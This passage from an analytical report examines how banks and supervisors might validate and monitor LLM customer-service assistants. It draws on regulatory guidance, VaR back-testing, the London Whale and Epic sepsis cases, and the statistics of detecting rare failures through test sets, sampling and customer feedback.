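| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Who reads the sample of conversations each week? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can staff switch it off and still handle the calls? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Has anyone retested the filter since the vendor's last update? |

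Under the purpose pillar, a bank may record what a system is and isn't for, which data it can access, and when a person should review or suspend it. The OCC suggests doing this before launch and again after a material change. Like limits of use, the record covers where the system is reliable, but it also covers what the system is allowed to do, which suits LLM products.

The component on model risk restores some of what footnote 3 left out. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the system's potential consequences, its rate of change, its non-determinism (giving different answers to the same question) and its reliance on models that vendors continuously update. The OCC has identified the features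 that make an LLM product hard to validate, but leaves open whether they call for more checking or allow less. A bank could cite constant vendor updates as a reason to test every week, or as a reason why a full validation isn't worth doing.

Monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm", which a test score can hide. Suppose the assistant answers 200,000 questions a month and gets 97% of them right, but once in every 20,000 questions it assures a customer that a scammer's payment request is genuine. Ten customers a month would get that answer, and some might lose their savings, yet fixing the fault would raise the average by only 0.005 percentage points. Random sampling would not help much either, because a sample of 500 answers has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the ten. The bank would do better to search the logs for conversations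 about payment requests and have staff read them.

A certifier could include scam questions in the test and might catch the fault before launch, but the OCC's wording also covers failures that nobody predicted.

The OCC says the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. It places testing in the assurance pillar with documentation, vendor risk, and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", the counterpart of effective challenge. Higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation". In 2011 the agencies wanted a degree of independence for models generally and let the depth of the work vary with risk. Under the OCC's current position, independence can vary too, so a bank that considered its assistant low-risk might let the team that built it do most of the checking.

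Nearly every suggestion in the framework uses the word "may", which is consistent with the framework's purpose. The OCC plans to revise it regularly as the technology changes. For now, it gives examiners good questions to ask but sets no standard for a bank's answers.

### State examiners

State-chartered banks answer to their state's banking agency as well as to a federal supervisor. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number. The four largest banks, however, all have national charters. In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect AI.

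The playbook also covers generative AI, which PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes is still outside federal model-risk guidance. The playbook probably matters most for smaller banks, since many fall below the $30 billion threshold and would get little from SR 26-2 even for their ordinary models. By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving banks and other financial firms clearer expectations for documenting how they use it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

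A written record of what a system does would help a certifier, who otherwise sees only the product's answers. But it doesn't amount to outcomes monitoring, because a bank could document its assistant thoroughly without ever checking whether customers received the right answers.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, has made the official case for leaving generative AI out of the new guidance. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech given ten days after the guidance appeared, argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose". She said new technology might need a different approach, and she expected banks' other risk management and governance practices to support its adoption in the meantime. The OCC's 2021 booklet on model risk, which discusses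 chatbots, gives some support to her claim that supervisors stretched the old guidance.

Rapid change is a less convincing reason to set validation aside. It is bad for one-off approvals and for rules that prescribe particular tests, but it makes continuing to check a product after launch more useful. Bowman also described a shift in supervision towards material financial risk, with priority for problems that lead to a bank's failure. That may be a sensible use of examiners' time, but a bank can misinform thousands of customers about fees without coming close to failure. A certificate is meant to serve customers who want protection from that kind of error.

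American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, welcomes the exclusion only in part. It agrees that rigidly applying the old framework to LLMs was slowing thoughtful deployment, and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but it sees danger in the failure to replace it. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its generative AI and who provides effective challenge, but will now do so on grounds of safety and soundness.

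The same article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and takes this as evidence that the guidance carried the full force of a supervisory expectation. This overstates the finding, because the Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include many policy statements that bind nobody. What examiners do is better evidence. In June, The Daily Record (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that AI comes up in every bank examination, although regulators were trying to understand its use and were not yet being prescriptive. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

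Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also holds that banks' existing obligations still apply. Regulators may have found definitive guidance impractical because the technology moves so fast, but Stanley argues that banks must still address its risks. Meghji, in *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch*, recommends extending SR 11-7 to high-risk AI instead of inventing a new system. As the FDIC's first chief innovation officer, Meghji gained knowledge of bank examinations, but now runs an AI company and has a commercial interest in how banks adopt AI.

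Meghji acknowledges that the old framework is a poor fit in places, such as for non-deterministic outputs, models the bank didn't train and continuous vendor updates, and wants banks to document each gap and the control that compensates for it. Meghji would also ask vendors what happens to a bank's risk ratings when the vendor sends out an update that the bank didn't request, didn't test and may not know about. The ratings are open to argument. Meghji's top tier includes anything that directly affects customer outcomes, which would seem to cover the bank's assistant, yet the same article uses a chatbot as its example of a low-tier system. A bank that would prefer less validation could therefore probably justify the lower rating.

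Some officials want much stricter supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap the recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator was mainly concerned about AI-enabled threats, not chatbots' mistakes about fees. But the same policies determine how much effect the exception in SR 26-2 has, so repealing them would strengthen supervision of LLM products without new guidance on AI.

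Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use the tools they already have to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, though he accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for them. The OCC's framework, which came out less than six weeks later, lends this some support because it builds on existing practices for model risk, vendors and compliance. The OCC evidently thought these practices could be adapted without a separate regime for AI.

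The limits the senator wants to remove partly determine whether the existing tools are enough, because examiners must be able to make banks fix the problems they find.

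## The record of outcomes analysis with conventional models

Supervisors went beyond guidance for value-at-risk (VaR) models and attached an automatic penalty to the results of outcomes analysis. Since the late 1990s, a bank that uses its own VaR model to calculate capital has had to back-test it, and must hold more capital if the results are bad enough. Few models seem easier to check, because a VaR is an amount in dollars, the bank makes a new forecast every trading day, and it knows its profit or loss by the next day. If outcomes analysis often fails with VaR models, it is unlikely to do better with a chatbot.

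### The Basel back-test

An international group of bank supervisors set out the test in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Using a VaR set at the 1% level, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the VaR, over the latest twelve months (about 250 trading days). It repeats the count every quarter, and the result falls into one of three zones:

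- **Green (0 to 4 exceptions).** The supervisor does nothing.
- **Yellow (5 to 9).** The supervisor normally raises the multiplier that turns VaR into required capital from 3 to between 3.40 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- **Red (10 or more).** The supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, raises the multiplier to 4 and requires the bank to start improving the model immediately.

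The yellow zone exists because luck can make a good model look bad, and the reverse. Suppose that an exception has the same probability *p* every day and that each day is independent of the others. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is then

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

The Committee used this formula to work out how often the test would mislead supervisors. Adding its results together by zone gives the following:

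| True exception rate | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the stated exception rate stays in it about 44% of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a VaR only about 12% too low doubles the number of exceptions, so the errors the test misses are mostly small. It rarely misses a model with five times the stated rate.

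If the alarm is set at 15 exceptions over 1,000 days, a sound model would trigger it about 8% of the time, and the model with the doubled rate would fail to trigger it about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank has probably changed both the model and what it trades.

Even here, the bank doesn't measure exactly what it forecast. The VaR assumes the bank holds the same positions until the next day, whereas the reported profit or loss includes trades made during the day and fees from customers. Fees are nearly always positive, so they can hide a faulty model. The Committee therefore urged banks to test the model against both their actual results and what they would have earned had they kept the same positions. Its current rules, which replaced the 1996 text, still call for back-tests. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the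 internal models approach* also covers tests of individual trading desks, which make it easier to trace a problem to its source.

### What the exceptions showed at real banks

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained the daily VaR forecasts and trading results of six large US banks, in most cases from January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions in total. The banks had 16, so on the whole their forecasts were too high. But 14 of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

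Only one of the six banks would have left the green zone, with five exceptions in those three months. None of the others had more than three in the whole period. Yet one of them, on its worst day, lost roughly ten times its average VaR for those months, and in the Basel count that day is a single exception. (The Committee did tell supervisors to worry more about large exceptions, but it did so in discussing banks already in the yellow zone.)

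Berkowitz and O'Brien also compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which uses the size of recent swings to forecast how widely tomorrow's result may vary. The banks' models drew on tens of thousands of trading positions. The GARCH model used only each bank's past profits and losses, yet it did at least as well overall. When markets became turbulent in August 1998, the GARCH VaRs at four of the five banks with exceptions rose by 80% to 250% from their level in the previous three months. The banks' own VaRs changed by between -20% and +30%. This comparison exposed a weakness that the exception count mostly missed, and it needed only data the banks were already collecting.

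Fee income partly explains why the VaRs were so high in normal times. Some banks also added up separate VaRs for different kinds of trading, as regulation required of banks that calculated them separately, which ignored the chance that losses in one would offset gains in another. The penalty probably contributed too, because it applied only to banks with too many exceptions. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, added this asymmetry to the paper's list of causes. A cautious VaR makes the back-test easier to pass, but it costs the bank some capital and is less useful as a measure of risk.

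The same thing happened on a larger scale a decade later. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Most of the banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007. After that, three had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days and the other two on about 5% and 10%. Most of the banks estimated VaR by applying one to five years of past market movements to their current positions, so the calm years before the crisis kept their estimates low for months after it began.

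Over the entire period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, because years of overly cautious estimates offset a crisis in which the models failed badly. O'Brien and Szerszen found the failure by splitting the data at June 2007 and by testing whether exceptions clustered, which they did at every bank. An LLM product's annual error rate could hide a bad month in the same way.

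In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran studied seven large international banks and also found that VaRs were too high before and after the crisis. During the crisis the banks differed, and some still overstated their risk. In *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), co-author Denis Pelletier warned that a VaR that doesn't follow the market could leave a bank short of capital. That study found that regulators' tests did not detect the problem, presumably because they count exceptions but ignore when they happen.

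The back-test still had some use. At an exception rate of 10%, a bank reaches five exceptions in about 50 trading days and ten in about 100. At 4%, it reaches five in about six months. A test on held-out data from the calm years would never have revealed the problem. But exceptions are days of heavy losses, so a bank that waits for enough of them to be sure has already taken those losses.

### The London Whale

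In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The case became known as the London Whale because the bank's London office made trades so large that they moved world markets. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on nearly 90,000 documents and gives an unusually detailed account of what validators and managers did as the warnings arrived.

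The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's excess deposits. On 16 January 2012, the portfolio's trades pushed the unit's VaR over its $95 million limit and the whole bank's VaR over its $125 million limit. The bank-wide breach lasted four days. The unit's staff blamed the VaR model and argued that a new one, then awaiting approval, would cut the unit's VaR by 44% to $57 million. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The Subcommittee found no significant action to reduce the VaR other than changing the model.

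There was some evidence that the old model overstated risk. Its VaR used a 95% threshold, so the bank's losses should have exceeded it about 12 times a year. Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, told the Subcommittee that they had not exceeded it once in the previous year, which would be very unlikely by chance. But the result covered the whole bank in a quiet year, and the unit used it to justify a lower VaR and more risk-taking in one fast-growing portfolio.

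The bank's Model Review Group validated the model. Hagan, who worked with the traders, had never built a VaR model before and did not fully understand the old one, so he couldn't explain exactly why his gave lower results. His written description had predicted higher ones. The bank would normally have run a new model beside the old one for several months, but Hagan didn't finish this one until November. On the day the limit went up, the head of the trading operation told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". JPMorgan's own task force later found some evidence that the validators hurried as a result, and may have been readier to overlook operational flaws apparent during the approval process. Once in use, the new model halved the portfolio's measured risk, and the traders added tens of billions of dollars in new positions. The bank went back to the old model in May.

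Meanwhile, the profit-and-loss record showed a $15 million loss on 23 January, the day Dimon and Hogan approved the higher limit. The next day, the trader who managed the portfolio wrote that it had begun to "lose money in an uncontrollable way". It lost money on each of the last nine days of January, more than $75 million in all.

That averages roughly $8 million a day, far below a VaR of $57 million, so losses of that size would not have counted as exceptions under either model. The run of nine losses was more informative than the number of exceptions, because it would have a probability of about 1 in 500 if gains and losses were equally likely each day. The record later became less reliable because the traders hid substantial losses for months by misvaluing their positions. Outcomes analysis depends on honest records, but the people who valued these trades had a reason to misstate them.

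Another warning came in early March, when staff outside the unit reported that, by a different risk measure, the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year under extreme conditions. The unit's chief market risk officer told the traders that the figures looked like "garbage". The Subcommittee concluded that taking the figure seriously even then would have prevented the disastrously large trades of late March.

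The bank therefore had a breached limit, a run of daily losses and an alarming forecast before the trades became public in April. Better statistics would not have solved the problem, because the people with enough authority to stop the trading raised the limit instead, and some of the unit's own risk managers, according to JPMorgan's task force, did not feel able to ask hard questions.

### The Epic sepsis model

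Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a shortage of test data does not explain the weak predictive power that the research suggests.

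In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the Epic sepsis model's scores with the outcomes of patients admitted to their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. MedCity News (2021) incorrectly described this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. It also reported that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients and identified only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

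In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis. Hospitals assign those codes to get paid, and the researchers thought them too imprecise to show who had sepsis and when it began. Epic had tested the model thoroughly, but against the wrong ground truth, and testing it on another 405,000 encounters with the same codes would not have revealed the problem.

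Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, so in at least one test the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, while in another it matched the best performance Epic had claimed. The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's apparent accuracy came from the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to alert.

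Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, with the old version running in the background. Running both versions at once is close to the parallel outcomes analysis that US bank supervisors recommended in 2011.

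| | Developer's AUC | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan (2021); 0.65–0.84 at four health systems (2026) |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems (2026) |

This time the developer's figures held up, perhaps because Epic and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis. The alerts were still a burden, because with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a threshold that suited one hospital would have been badly wrong at another. A certifier that tested the model at a single hospital would have learned little about how to use it elsewhere.

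Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because their definition of sepsis requires that staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts could also prompt staff to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates with those from before the change and found no significant difference.

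### What detection depended on

The forecasts were numbers, so nobody had to judge them one at a time. A bank that forecasts VaR exceptions on 1% of days has set a standard in advance for how many are too many. Epic's score has no such standard, but the researchers could still rank patients by it and see who became ill. The bank's customer-service assistant produces neither a probability nor a rank, so someone has to decide whether each answer was right before the bank can count errors.

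The results also came quickly. A trading bank waits a day for them, and in the 2026 sepsis study the median time from the model's warning to the onset of sepsis ranged from about 2 to 10 hours across health systems. By contrast, a wrong answer from the assistant may never produce a result.

Repeated use of a model helped outcomes analysis only to the extent that it yielded enough bad events. Wong and colleagues had 7,401 sepsis cases, enough to measure the AUC at each health system to within about 0.01. A Basel back-test of a sound model yields only two or three exceptions, so it cannot reliably distinguish good models from mediocre ones. The same limit applies to an assistant's rare but dangerous errors, however many questions it answers.

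Finding a fault did not guarantee that anyone would fix it. The researchers who tested Epic's model could publish their results but couldn't make a hospital switch it off. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. The Basel Committee had dealt with this problem by setting the consequences in advance. Ten exceptions automatically raise a bank's capital requirement, and with five to nine the bank has to prove that its model is sound. A certifier could write a similar rule into its contracts, so that a certificate lapses when the error rate in live use passes a stated limit, but it would need an error count that the vendor could not adjust.

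## What a test set and live monitoring can each detect

Suppose the bank's assistant sometimes overstates how long customers have to dispute a card payment, and some of them miss the deadline and lose the money. About one conversation in 100 concerns these deadlines, and the assistant gets 2% of those wrong, so the failure occurs about once in 5,000 conversations. Whether reviewers find it depends mostly on how many conversations they check and how often they recognise a wrong answer.

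### Rare failures and the size of the test

Let $p$ be the probability that a case contains the failure, and let $n$ be the number of cases someone judges. A single case is free of the failure with probability $1-p$. If the cases are independent and the judge recognises every failure, the chance of seeing at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs on 1 in 5,000 customer questions, a test set of 1,000 similar questions has about an 18% chance of including at least one that triggers it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 15,000 questions.

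An LLM product can pass every question in a test set and still fail in use. If it passes all $n$ questions, setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of roughly $3/n$, known as the rule of three. No failures in 1,000 questions therefore means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%. An assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month could still fail in about 300 of them.

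Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which adds that it also works for subgroups. Subgroups are where a short exam looks weakest. If ten of the 1,000 questions concern dispute deadlines and the assistant gets all ten right, its error rate on that subject could still be as high as 26%. (The shortcut gives 30%, but it is too rough for so few cases.)

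Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean test result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two different failure rates. A run of 1,000 questions with no failures is about 150 times more probable if the true failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.1 times more probable if the rate is one in 10,000 than if it is one in 5,000. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who call safety benchmarks close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports that argument, at least for sufficiently common failures.

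*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found no failures in 100,000 attempts for some combinations of model and question template. Even then, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about three per 100,000. The failures that did occur were concentrated in particular inputs, so a tester who finds one should try similar questions next.

These calculations assume independent questions, but experts tend to write questions in families. Ten versions of one overdraft question tell the certifier less than ten unrelated questions. Kaur gives the usual correction:

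$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in each family, $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent questions that would be about as informative. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 questions are about as informative as 526 independent ones, and the chance of revealing the wrong deadline drops from 18% to roughly 10%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the uncertainty was three times what the simple formula implied.

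Repeating a question doesn't add a new question to the test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't tell from the published figures how often a single response, which is what a user receives, was harmful. A certifier that repeats its questions should publish both the number of questions that produced a failure and the number of responses that failed.

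### Live volume and recognition

About 20 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations contain the wrong deadline. If experts review a random 1% of all the conversations, or 1,000, they have an 18% chance of catching the failure, the same as with the test set. That chance falls to 13% if they miss 30% of the wrong deadlines they review.

Now let $N$ be the number of live conversations and $r$ the chance that the bank recognises any given failure, by whatever route. The chance that it recognises at least one is

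$$1-(1-pr)^N$$

Suppose 5% of failures lead to a complaint and staff interpret each complaint correctly. The bank then has a 63% chance of discovering the problem within a month and a 95% chance within three months.

| Check | Cases covered | Share of failures recognised | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam with questions like customers' own | 1,000 | 100% | 18% |
| Random review of one month's conversations | 1,000 | 100% | 18% |
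| The same review, with less careful reviewers | 1,000 | 70% | 13% |
| One month's complaints | 100,000 | 5% | 63% |
| One month's complaints | 100,000 | 1% | 18% |
| One month's complaints | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A month of live use covers a hundred times as many cases as the test set, but this advantage disappears if the bank recognises only one in a hundred failures. If it recognises fewer, testing is more likely to find the problem than a month of complaints.

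Nobody seems to have a good figure for chatbots to check the 5% against, but drug safety offers a parallel, because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of adverse reactions are reported. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme.

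Those doctors knew that the patient was ill. A customer whose dispute the bank rejects as late may not remember where the wrong date came from, and staff have to connect the complaint with a conversation from weeks earlier, so 5% may be too high an estimate for this failure.

Complaints also arrive only after a customer has been harmed. At a recognition rate of 5%, an average of 20 customers receive the wrong deadline by the time the bank recognises its first case. For a 95% chance of recognising at least one case, 59 customers would have to receive the wrong deadline.

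### A subject missing from the test

Enlarging the test set doesn't help if it still leaves out a subject that customers ask about. Kaur shows mathematically that, without some assumption linking test questions to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about a test set on bank fees, because the harmful requests weren't meant to resemble ordinary use.

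Suppose 5% of conversations now concern the new payment scam, which the exam doesn't cover. The assistant gets 80% of these right and 98% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.05\times 80\%+0.95\times 98\%=97.1\%$$

One in five answers about the scam is wrong, but average accuracy has dropped by less than a percentage point, and the test-set score is still 98%.

A random sample of live conversations does include the scam, but it needs to be large to show such a small fall. The usual formula for the number of cases is

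$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the error rate the bank expects (2%) and $p_1$ is the actual one (2.9%). The value $z_\alpha$ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting surprises in either direction, and $z_\beta$ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The answer is about 2,100 judged conversations.

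If the bank samples the scam conversations separately, it needs to review only a few dozen. Suppose staff judge 30 of them and investigate if they find three or more errors. An assistant that was 98% accurate on these conversations would trigger an investigation about 2% of the time, and one that was 80% accurate would trigger it 96% of the time.

The bank can sample by segment like this only if it knows the segment exists. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) propose using software to group conversations by topic and watching for a rise in the share that fits no existing group. They haven't tested how well this method works on live traffic. The bank could also review a random sample of 600 conversations and then sort the results by topic, which would give it roughly 30 conversations about the scam.

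Sorting by topic creates more chances for a false alarm. If the bank applies the three-error rule to each of 20 equal-sized topics, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%. Requiring four errors reduces that to about 6% and still catches the scam 88% of the time, which seems a good trade-off.

### Changed questions and changed answers

The new scam changes what customers ask, so it shifts $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs $X$. When the bank raises its overdraft fee, customers may ask the same questions as before, but the right answer is different. This changes $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between an input and its outcome or right answer $Y$.

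Software can detect a shift in inputs without any right answers, by comparing this month's questions with last month's. That comparison can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the difference on about 590,000 card transactions by introducing artificial changes and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. Indirect signals detected the input shifts in every monitoring window but never detected a changed relation when the inputs stayed the same. More data would not have helped, because the signals contained no information about that change.

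The bank can look up its own fees, so it is in a better position here than a fraud team, which can't look up criminals' new methods.

Monitoring inputs can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Customers may ask more about card limits every December, and the assistant may answer all of those questions correctly. Looser thresholds then miss shifts that matter. Solozobov notes that financial firms commonly use a population stability index above 0.2 as a sign of a significant shift. The index compares the share of cases in each category before ($e_i$) and after ($a_i$):

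$$\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If scam questions grow fivefold, from 1% to 5% of conversations, and everything else shrinks in proportion, the index is only 0.07. A bank using the standard threshold would therefore see no alarm.

Solozobov calls the wait for true outcomes a "blind period" and argues that frameworks such as SR 11-7 assume access to outcomes that don't exist yet. This criticism is a little unfair, because the 2011 text called for early-warning metrics for that reason. But a credit model's blind period eventually ends, while the assistant's may last until someone at the bank checks the answer.

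### Who complains

Ratings and complaints can reveal that a failure exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Let $q$ be the share of right answers, $a$ the chance that a customer who received a right answer rates it, and $b$ the chance that a customer who received a wrong one does. If every customer who leaves a rating judges the answer correctly, the share of positive ratings is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

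Suppose that in a month of 100,000 conversations 97% of answers are right, and that 0.5% of customers with right answers leave a thumbs up and 10% of those with wrong answers leave a thumbs down. The bank receives 485 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, so 62% of its ratings are positive. It would receive almost the same ratings if only 90% of answers were right and the response rates were 0.54% and 3%. The bank can't work out its accuracy from ratings alone, even with more months of data, because it has two counts and three unknowns: the accuracy and the two response rates.

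Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed LLM product where the raw feedback implied 34% quality and a corrected estimate gave 83%. To test their correction, they simulated selective ratings on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method, which weighted each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings and used outside knowledge of how response rates vary, was off by 4 to 13 points. Versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

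One proposal is that an operator can learn what it needs from the feedback channel itself, from how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outweigh them. That seems optimistic, because those figures depend on both the quality of the answers and who responds. It is simpler to have staff review a random sample of conversations. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 15 wrong answers if accuracy was 97% and about 50 if it was 90%.

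Ratings may be very sparse too. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on 0.6% of turns. Their software detected positive or negative sentiment in the developers' messages on about 8% of turns, so what users type next may be a richer source than the rating buttons. Both signals measure satisfaction, however, and Nam and colleagues point out that users can be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer. For example, a bank customer who is told that a deadline is later than it really is will probably be pleased.

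Trends in ratings are somewhat safer to use than levels. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that people who rate Claude's answers are a self-selected group, so rates among them shouldn't be compared with rates in general traffic, though changes over time remain informative. This holds only if the same sort of people keep responding. If the bank makes the rating button more prominent, the trend may change for that reason alone.

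Users' messages can still contain information that no automated check has. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to an answer, and asked two models to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model graded the answers, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. The gap also appeared in answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where the grading was much more reliable.

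But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the objections, and it classified only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were matters of taste or circumstance. Someone at the bank has to do the same sorting before a complaint counts as a recognised failure.

### Checking again and again

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable for a test that is run once. A bank that tests a new sample every week at the same standard has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If staff investigate several of these and find nothing, they may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

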